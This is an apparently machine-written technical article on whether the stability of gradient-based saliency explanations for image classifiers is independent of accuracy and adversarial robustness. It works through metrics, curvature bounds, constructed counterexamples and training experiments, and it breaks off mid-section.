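# Is the stability of gradient-based explanations separate from a classifier's accuracy and adversarial robustness?

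## Gradient-based explanations and the properties being compared

A gradient-based explanation, often called an attribution map or saliency map, is a list of scores that measure how strongly a classifier's output responds to each feature of an input. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image to see how much each pixel counted in a particular prediction. Explanation stability is how little the scores change when the input changes slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives a medical reason for wanting it. Suppose a classifier labels a tissue image as malignant, and the heatmap highlights a region that the doctor then examines. If a second image that looks identical received the same label but its heatmap highlighted a different region, the doctor would have little reason to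 act on either heatmap.

A classifier's accuracy and resistance to deliberate attack have been studied longer and more thoroughly than the stability of its explanations. Researchers disagree about whether stability is a separate property or a by-product of these two, and about how to measure it. Nearly all their experiments use image classifiers, so the running example here is a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes and labels one particular photograph "gazelle".

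### The class score and the explanations built on its gradient

The network receives the photograph as a list of $d$ pixel values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. Its prediction is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

Here, $f(x)$ is the score of the predicted class, which is gazelle in this example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines $f$ as the score before the softmax, the network's last step, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) allows either the score or the probability. The score and the probability have different gradients, so a stability value for one may not hold for the other.

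The simplest explanation is the plain gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

$$\Phi(x) = \nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

If brightening the seventh pixel by 0.01 raises the gazelle score by 0.03, that pixel's entry is about 3. A negative entry means that brightening the pixel lowers the score, and it is not obvious whether to keep the sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign, although both are balls. With handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative.

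Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$, where $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard the product as a reasonable starting point for deep networks too. However, Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with value zero always scores zero. If black has the value zero, the heatmap for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

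Both explanations also break down where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single feature,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

where the ReLU is a very common building block of neural networks. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give the feature no credit at all, although moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole of the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $b$ (for photographs, usually an all-black image) to the input:

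$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property known as completeness. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral.

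SmoothGrad averages as well, but over a cloud of noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\text{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is an independent draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues judged the heatmaps best when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad uses this noise to compute the explanation. A stability test first adds separate noise to the photograph, then compares the SmoothGrad maps of the altered and original photographs.

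### Accuracy, adversarial accuracy and explanation stability

Suppose there are $N$ test photographs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$. Accuracy is the share that the network labels correctly:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{class}(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Adversarial accuracy is the same share after an attacker has altered every photograph. For each one the attacker searches for a change $\delta_i$, no larger than some limit $r$, that makes the network err:

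$$\text{AdvAcc} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{class}(x_i + \delta_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \|\delta_i\| \le r$$

Adversarial accuracy is the usual measure of classification robustness, that is, how well predictions withstand small changes chosen to cause errors. The size of a change is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. An adversarial accuracy means little without the limit $r$ on this size and the name of the attack, because a weak attack finds few errors and makes the network look more robust than it is.

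Explanation stability is how close $\Phi(x')$ stays to $\Phi(x)$ when $x'$ is a slightly altered copy of $x$ with the same predicted class. Many researchers call it explanation robustness or attributional robustness. Others call it low "sensitivity", which can be confusing because Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the requirement that a feature receive a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and have different predictions.

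Accuracy and adversarial accuracy are defined using the true labels and do not involve $\Phi$. The explanation for a photograph of a goat can be stable even if the network mistakes the goat for a gazelle, because stability depends on $\Phi$ and not on the true label. These definitions do not settle whether the three properties change together in practice, since training that changes one property of a network may well change the others.

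### Benign noise and explanation attacks

The altered copy $x'$ can come from benign noise or from an explanation attack. Benign noise is a random change not intended to do harm, such as the grain of a camera sensor or Gaussian noise that an experimenter adds to each pixel. An explanation attack is a small change that somebody searches for because it alters the explanation but not the prediction. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanation attacks from the usual adversarial attack, which is meant to change the prediction.

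Researchers require the prediction to stay the same because, if noise turned "gazelle" into "impala", the second heatmap would explain a different decision and its scores could properly differ. Nielsen and colleagues require scores to stay similar after a small change that does not affect the decision, but to reflect a change that flips it. An explanation attack searches for a suitable change to the input and rejects any candidate that flips the class. Benign noise involves no such search, but small noise tends to leave the winning class ahead, and an experimenter can set aside the copies for which it does not.

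The explanation can change under these conditions because it depends on the gradient, while the predicted class depends only on which score is highest. If the gazelle score is 9.1 and the runner-up's is 6.0, noise can shift both by several tenths without changing the label. The gradient consists of slopes, and these can be very different at two inputs with nearly equal scores. How much the slopes differ depends on the curvature of $f$, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the input moves.

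### Putting a number on stability

A toy example helps here. Suppose a picture has only five pixels, and an experimenter makes two noisy copies of it, A and B. Both lie at a distance of 0.5 from the original and both keep its label. The explanations, scaled so that each column sums to one, are these:

| Pixel | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
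| 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The straight-line distance between the original explanation and copy A's is $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.01^2}$, or about 0.095. For copy B, it is about 0.212. Three common measures use such distances.

The local Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the worst case nearby. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use it in this form for explanations of raw pixels:

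$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Copy A gives 0.095/0.5, or 0.19, and copy B gives 0.42, so the ratio for this picture is at least 0.42. Because nobody can try every neighbour, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran an optimiser with a budget of 200 evaluations for most methods, which gives a lower bound on the ratio.

Maximum sensitivity, or max-sensitivity, drops the division:

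$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)\|$$

The estimate from the two copies alone is 0.212. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed this version in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* and show that it can never exceed $L(x)$ times $r$. They prefer it because the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit in ReLU networks. In the one-feature network from earlier, for example, the gradient is 1 just below $x = 1$ and 0 just above. The explanation changes by 1 between 0.99 and 1.01, a distance of 0.02, so the ratio is 50. It also changes by 1 between 0.999 and 1.001, but there the ratio is 500. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the scores do, and random sampling gives a workable estimate of it.

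Average sensitivity replaces the worst case by the typical one:

$$\text{SENS}_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\|\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise from a stated distribution. The mean over the two copies is about 0.15. A mean is the natural choice when the concern is benign noise, and a maximum is suitable when the concern is an attacker. Some later measures divide by the change in the network's output instead of the change in its input.

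An explanation can score well on all three because it ignores the image. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation, which gives every photograph the same list of scores, has the lowest possible sensitivity. Their results also show that sensitivity depends heavily on the method of explanation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23. Applied to gradient times input, it lowered max-sensitivity from 1.16 to 0.59 on ImageNet but left it at 1.15 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. SmoothGrad's averaging does not alter the network, so accuracy and adversarial accuracy did not change. A stability figure therefore describes a classifier together with a method of explanation.

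Distances have a practical drawback: multiply every score by ten and the distance grows tenfold, though the heatmap looks the same. Many experimenters therefore use similarity scores. Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two explanations rank the pixels. If $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no scores tie,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

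It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. In copy A pixels 2 and 3 have traded places and the rest keep their ranks. The squared differences are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the $k$ highest-scoring pixels before and after, $T_k(x)$ and $T_k(x')$:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k}$$

With $k = 2$, the original explanation selects pixels 1 and 2 and copy A selects pixels 1 and 3, so the overlap is one half. In copy B, pixels 3 and 5 trade places. The squared rank differences add up to 8 and $\rho$ falls to 0.6, but the top-2 overlap is 1. The two measures therefore rank the copies in opposite orders, and which copy has the more stable explanation depends on whether the lower ranks matter to the reader of the heatmap.

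Neither score takes account of where the pixels lie. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from the comparison of photographs and treats the two heatmaps $u$ and $v$ as pictures:

$$\text{SSIM}(u, v) = \frac{(2\mu_u \mu_v + C_1)(2\sigma_{uv} + C_2)}{(\mu_u^2 + \mu_v^2 + C_1)(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_v^2 + C_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ capture brightness, the variances $\sigma^2$ capture contrast, and the covariance $\sigma_{uv}$ captures shared structure. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes the index in small windows and averages the results. Jyoti and colleagues explain that identical maps score 1 and that a score of 0 indicates no structural similarity.

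### How the question arose

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups noticed that explanations could change while predictions did not. Smilkov and colleagues took one photograph, added one sample of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and moved in a straight line from the clean image to the noisy one. The two images looked alike, and the network classified every image between them correctly. But the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. One pixel in one photograph is weak evidence, and they used it mainly to motivate averaging gradients.

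Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly changed each pixel by plus or minus 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For all three explanation methods they tested, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. Explanation attacks of the same size reduced the overlap much further, without changing any predicted label and with little effect on the network's confidence.

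The random noise result shows that individual pixel scores are unreliable, which is a weaker claim than that the heatmap points to a different object. The 30 per cent overlap is far above chance, since two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 photograph would share about 2 per cent. Ghorbani and colleagues also observe that random noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact and changed them only in local pockets. The statement about unchanged labels covers the attacked photographs, and the only evidence that labels stayed the same under random noise is three example pictures, of an airedale, a damselfly and a lighter.

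They also argued that if the gradients at the two inputs differ greatly, the cause is the network rather than a failure of the explanation method, because the gradient correctly gives the slope at both inputs. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they compared the direction in which the explanation changes fastest with the direction in which the class score changes fastest, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

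The clearest example with benign noise comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who added a little Gaussian noise to a handwritten digit. The predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the explanations from several popular methods varied visibly. This is again a single image, but a substantial change in the prediction can't account for the variation.

Researchers have since interpreted such findings in four ways. Some treat stability as a separate property that needs its own test, because an accurate and attack-resistant classifier can lack it. Others link it to classification robustness, because adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to raise its loss, stabilises both the gradients and the predictions. A third group objects to the measurements, arguing that part of any change in an explanation reflects a change in the model's own behaviour and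 that a fair measure of stability has to remove that part. A fourth group sees little value in stability until someone has shown that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually relies on.

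## Why the properties can come apart in principle

Explanation stability can vary separately from accuracy and adversarial robustness because the three depend on different features of the classifier's scores. Accuracy depends on the sign of the margin, which is the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Adversarial robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the slope of the scores. The stability of a gradient-based explanation depends on the curvature of the scores. Two examples, a linear classifier and a score with a fine ripple added, show how far the three properties can diverge.

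### Margin, slope and curvature

For a photograph $x$ with true label $y$, the margin is

$$M(x) = S_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} S_j(x)$$

The network is right when $M(x)$ is positive, so accuracy is the share of photographs with a positive margin. If the photograph scored earlier does show a gazelle, its margin is the gazelle score of 9.1 minus the runner-up's 6.0, or 3.1. A margin of 0.001 would count just as much towards accuracy.

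The size of the margin matters once somebody alters the photograph. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, work out how large a change has to be before it can alter the prediction. Suppose the network predicts class $c$ and the attacker wants class $j$. The gap between the two scores after a change $\delta$ equals the original gap plus the slope of the gap, accumulated along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$:

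$$(S_c - S_j)(x + \delta) = (S_c - S_j)(x) + \int_0^1 \big(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_j\big)(x + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

If the slope of the gap is at most $K$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the photograph, the integral can reduce the gap by at most $K\|\delta\|$. The network therefore cannot switch to class $j$ as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \min\left(R, \; \frac{S_c(x) - S_j(x)}{K}\right)$$

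and the smallest such value over all rival classes is a guaranteed safe radius. With a gap of 3.1 and a slope of at most 10, no change shorter than 0.31 can flip the prediction.

The slope limit $K$ has to hold only near the photograph. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a version with a single global limit for all inputs, which is simpler but usually weaker. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between classes, so the steepest slope anywhere is a poor guide to the slope near a particular photograph. In their experiments, the local limits were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

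Explanation stability depends on something else, namely how the slope changes from one input to the next. A Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H(x)\,\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \, \partial x_j}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column per pixel. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which pixel $i$'s score changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter. For the plain gradient, the explanation therefore changes by about $H\delta$:

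$$\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

The exact change is the integral of $H(x + t\delta)\,\delta$ over the same straight line. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) uses an integral of this kind to bound the change. If the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H$ never exceeds $H^*$, the explanation changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a tighter first-order estimate, in which the gradient changes within a distance $r$ by at most $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$. If that eigenvalue is 50, a step of 0.01 can change the gradient by up to 0.5. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also traces the worst-case change to the largest curvature. An attacker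 can choose the direction with the largest eigenvalue, whereas random noise spreads over all directions and usually changes the gradient less than an attack of the same length.

These limits grow with the scale of $f$, just as distances between explanations do. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. For small changes, this normalised curvature limits the relative change in the gradient:

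$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \lesssim \|\delta\| \, C(x), \qquad C(x) = \frac{\|H(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

Srinivas and colleagues trained a standard 18-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. Its average normalised curvature was about 271, so a step of about 0.004 (1/271) in the worst direction could change the gradient by as much as its own length, if the approximation holds that far. They use the gradient of the loss rather than of raw class scores because predictions and softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the gradient of a single score need not reflect how the model behaves.

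Other explanation methods also depend on slope. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) works through a model with a single layer, $f(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, where $h$ is a smooth function of one number. Its gradient is $h'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so a change $\delta$ in the input moves the plain gradient by at most

$$\max|h''| \; \|w\|^2 \, \|\delta\|$$

If the curvature is zero, the plain gradient cannot change. The bound on the change in Integrated Gradients has a similar curvature term, which grows with the distance from the baseline, and an additional term $\max|h'| \, \|w\| \, \|\delta\|$. Integrated Gradients can therefore change even where the curvature is zero.

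### Why ReLU networks change explanation in jumps

The Taylor argument needs a second derivative, but the ReLU's second derivative is undefined at zero and zero everywhere else. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, within each of which the same neurons are active. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) notes that the gradient of each class score is constant inside a region and can jump at its boundary. The Hessian inside a region is therefore zero even if the explanation is unstable, because the gradient changes only at the boundaries.

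A neuron with input $z(x)$ that adds $a \cdot \text{ReLU}(z(x))$ to the class score can make the gradient jump while the score stays continuous. When $z$ is negative, the neuron adds nothing to either. When $z$ is positive, it adds $a\,z(x)$ to the score and $a\nabla z(x)$ to the gradient. The score doesn't jump when $z$ crosses zero, because $a\,z(x)$ is zero there, but the gradient jumps by $a\nabla z(x)$.

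Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two pixels and two neurons:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

At the input $(0.01, -0.012)$ only the second neuron is active, and the gradient is about $(0.71, -0.71)$. At $(0.01, 0.012)$ only the first is active, and the gradient is about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The classifier's score is 0.0156 at both inputs, but the explanation rotates by 90 degrees and the second pixel's attribution changes sign.

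Because the ordinary Hessian misses these jumps, researchers use substitutes. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) uses the difference between the gradients of two adjacent regions in place of the second derivative. Srinivas and colleagues measured curvature on a network that uses a close, smooth approximation of the ReLU. Many small jumps close together affect the explanation much as smooth curvature does, whereas a few large jumps would leave it unchanged over long stretches and then suddenly change much of it.

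How often the gradient jumps depends on how close the boundaries are. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance at which some neuron first switches:

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|}$$

The minimum is over all hidden neurons, and the gradient provably stays the same within this distance of $x$. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance at 10,000 random points for small, fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The average was between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, which is 0.002 to 0.0075 for 200 neurons. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the same units typically moves an image about 0.01 towards or away from the nearest boundary. If the boundary is flat, the chance of crossing it is between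 about 23 and 42 per cent, and the noise may cross other boundaries too. These results indicate how often the gradient jumps but not how far, since one switching neuron may contribute very little to the explanation.

An input's distance to the edge of its region differs from its distance to an adversarial example, where the predicted class changes. Hanin and Rolnick also suggest that the first distance is a rough lower limit on the second, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different classes. If so, explanation stability and classification robustness would tend to go together. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes a training method that increases both distances, because its robustness guarantee requires both to be large. In a linear classifier, however, an input can be far from the edge of its region but close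 to an adversarial example.

### A stable explanation from a classifier that is easy to attack

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish gazelles from impalas in pictures of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{10{,}000} \, x_{10{,}000}, \qquad w_i = \pm 1$$

and answers "gazelle" if $f(x)$ is positive and "impala" if it is negative. Here $f$ is the gazelle score minus the impala score, and the explanation is the gradient of $f$. Half the weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$. In one photograph of a gazelle, the pixels with positive weights average 0.51 and the others average 0.49, so the margin is $5{,}000 \times 0.51 - 5{,}000 \times 0.49 = 100$.

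The gradient is $w$ for every photograph, so neither noise nor an attack can change it. The local Lipschitz ratio and both sensitivities are therefore zero, and the explanation is identical before and after any change to the photograph.

Now suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every pixel. Some of the 10,000 contributions raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of $0.02 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 2$. The margin is fifty times that, so the noise has practically no chance of changing the prediction.

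An attacker can make the contributions add up by lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. This reduces the score by $0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 200$, from 100 to −100, and the answer becomes "impala". Any change of more than 0.01 per pixel in these directions is enough, because Hein and Andriushchenko's limit is exact for linear classifiers and here equals $100 / 10{,}000$. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.01 is less than three levels of brightness.

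If the classifier labels every test picture correctly with a margin of 100, its accuracy is 100 per cent and its adversarial accuracy under changes of 0.02 per pixel is zero. Swapping the two class names reduces its ordinary accuracy to zero as well. The gradient is equally stable in both cases. Lee and colleagues note more generally that a stable gradient can be large or small, and that a large gradient probably helps an attacker whether or not it is stable.

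Yeh and colleagues' warning about constant explanations applies only partly here. The gradient is the same for every photograph, but it is correct because the classifier always uses the same weights. Gradient times input varies between photographs. For the picture above, its vector of scores has a length of about 50, and the noise changes the vector by about 2, or 4 per cent. Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline gives the same numbers for a linear model, so both methods are slightly unstable here even though $f$ has no curvature.

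### An unstable explanation from a classifier that is hard to attack

The opposite case needs a score with very high curvature that hardly affects its value. Let $g$ be the difference between two class scores, as before, with a slope of at most 1 everywhere and a value of 1 at the photograph $x$. Any change shorter than 1 leaves $g$ positive, so the guaranteed safe radius is 1. Now add a fine ripple in the direction of a unit vector $u$:

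$$f(x) = g(x) + 0.01 \sin(1000 \, u \cdot x)$$

The sine lies between −1 and 1, so it changes the score by at most 0.01. After a change of length $\|\delta\|$, $g$ is at least $1 - \|\delta\|$ and $f$ is at least $0.99 - \|\delta\|$, so the guaranteed safe radius falls only from 1 to 0.99. Accuracy is unchanged if every test picture has a margin above 0.01.

The effect on the gradient is much larger, because differentiating the sine brings out a factor of 1,000:

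$$\nabla f(x) = \nabla g(x) + 10 \cos(1000 \, u \cdot x) \, u$$

The original gradient has length at most 1, and the ripple adds a term with amplitude 10. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 typically shifts $u \cdot x$ by about 0.01, which shifts the angle inside the cosine by about 10 radians, or more than one and a half cycles. After the noise, the added term is practically a fresh random draw between $-10u$ and $10u$.

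With a single ripple, the added term always points along $u$ or opposite to it, so a heatmap of absolute values would show a similar pattern most of the time, with varying strength. Ten ripples in perpendicular directions, each with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, would make the pattern change as well. Together they still move the score by at most 0.01, but each adds its own term of amplitude 10 to the gradient, and noise changes the ten terms independently.

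Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee would greatly understate the robustness of $f$. With one ripple, the slope of $f$ can reach 11. Dividing the margin of about 1 by this slope gives a safe radius of only about 0.09. The true radius is at least 0.99 because the score depends on the slope accumulated along the whole path, and the ripple's upward and downward slopes nearly cancel.

Srinivas and colleagues make the stronger claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness, because a small gradient at the photograph offers little protection if high curvature lets the gradient grow quickly nearby. They support this with an upper limit on how far the score can move, a limit that increases with curvature. This proves that low curvature and a small gradient are together sufficient for robustness, but not that high curvature makes a classifier fragile. The curvature of the ripple reaches $0.01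 \times 1000^2 = 10{,}000$, but the same cancellation leaves the classifier almost as robust as before.

A smooth score still limits how far the gradient can change. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, two gradients can differ by at most $2L$. Wang and colleagues state a related theorem in which $L$ limits the local Lipschitz ratio of the plain gradient, but that version cannot hold for all inputs because the ratio has no upper limit near a ReLU boundary. The $2L$ limit does little to ensure that heatmaps look stable. Dividing $f$ by ten also divides the limit by ten, but after rescaling, the heatmaps look exactly as unstable as before.

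### Averaging away the ripple

SmoothGrad can remove the ripple from the explanation. Wang and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies equals the gradient of a blurred version of the score, in which each value is replaced by a Gaussian average of the values around it. Blurring hardly affects a function that varies slowly, but it flattens a fast oscillation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[10 \cos(1000 \, u \cdot (x + \varepsilon))\big] = 10 \, e^{-(1000\sigma)^2 / 2} \cos(1000 \, u \cdot x)$$

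With $\sigma = 0.01$, the exponential factor is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so the exact average contains practically no ripple. If $g$ is nearly linear over distances of about $\sigma$, the average is close to $\nabla g(x)$.

In practice the average is over a limited number of copies. Each copy adds a ripple term of $10\cos(\cdot)$. Because its angle is almost random, the term has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{2}$, or about 7.1. Averaging 50 copies leaves an error of about $7.1/\sqrt{50} = 1$, which is as large as the original gradient. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little benefit beyond 50 copies on their photographs, but for this classifier 50 would leave the explanation unreliable.

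### From constructed functions to trained networks

The examples prove that explanation stability and classification robustness do not imply each other. The linear classifier has perfectly stable explanations but is easy to attack, while the rippled classifier is hard to attack but has unstable explanations. The examples do not prove that trained networks behave like either classifier. Nobody obtained the ripple by training on photographs, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it.

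Training could also link the two properties. An appendix to *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* expands the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the quantity that training reduces, to second order:

$$\mathcal{L}(x + \delta) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx \nabla \mathcal{L} \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the loss. Adversarial training reduces the largest such change that an attacker can cause, so it puts pressure on the slope and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the same time. Lee and colleagues similarly expect that training for stable outputs may help to stabilise gradients indirectly. The expansion is only an approximation, however, and a combined pressure on slope and curvature does not guarantee that both fall.

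Some evidence from a trained network suggests that predictions can stay mostly accurate while explanations change. Dombrowski and colleagues added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. Accuracy fell only mildly, while the similarity of the explanations fell sharply. For a ReLU network trained without any measure to stabilise its explanations, the average correlation between the plain gradients before and after the noise was 0.73 at the lowest noise level, 0.57 at 1 per cent and 0.32 at the highest. The comparison is uneven, because a prediction stays correct as long as the margin is positive, whereas a correlation reflects every change in the scores. The experiment also tested noise rather than attacks, so it cannot establish whether networks that resist attack better have more stable explanations.

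Stronger evidence would come from changing one property and observing the other. Researchers have already produced models with nearly equal accuracy and very different explanations. Srinivas and colleagues found that one existing training method cut normalised curvature about fourfold while adversarial accuracy barely changed. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* that they can change resistance to explanation attacks without changing classification robustness.

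## Experiments that change explanation stability while holding the classifier's performance

Dombrowski and colleagues made explanations more stable by lowering the curvature of a small image classifier, with almost no loss of accuracy. They did not measure how well their networks resist adversarial attacks, so their results support separating stability only from accuracy. The numbers Chen and colleagues report also support separating stability from classification robustness, but they do not support the claim that flattening the explanation landscape makes explanations easier to attack.

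### Lowering curvature at nearly constant accuracy

Since the size of the Hessian limits how far the plain gradient can move, Dombrowski and colleagues asked what determines that size. They prove a limit for fully connected networks of any depth. For two layers it comes to

$$\|H\|_F \le s \, c \, \|A\|_F^2 \, \|B\|_F \, \big(1 + s \, \|B\|_F\big)$$

where $A$ and $B$ hold the weights of the first and second layer, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numbers $s$ and $c$ are the steepest slope and the strongest curvature of the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Halving all the weights lowers this limit at least eightfold.

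The formula suggests keeping the weights small, which weight decay does by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. It also suggests a smoother activation function than the ReLU, such as softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The softplus function's slope never exceeds 1, and its curvature never exceeds $\beta/4$. It bends gently when $\beta$ is small and reproduces the kink of the ReLU when $\beta$ is very large. In principle, a network could undo the effect of a small $\beta$, because a network with $\beta = 1$ and suitably rescaled weights can compute the same function as one with $\beta = 10$. Dombrowski and colleagues found that training from scratch did not produce this rescaling.

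They also penalised curvature directly by adding a term with weight $\zeta$ to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \zeta \, \|H(x)\|_F^2, \qquad \|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\|Hv\|^2\big], \quad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Computing the whole Hessian would take a separate pass through the network for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. Computing the product $Hv$ takes much less computation, and a single random $v$ gave an estimate of the Hessian's size with a relative error of about 6 per cent.

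Dombrowski and colleagues trained one network for each combination of settings, all with the same design of four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They scaled every heatmap to sum to one so that the overall size of the gradient could not affect the comparison. They measured similarity as the Pearson correlation between heatmaps computed before and after adding Gaussian noise.

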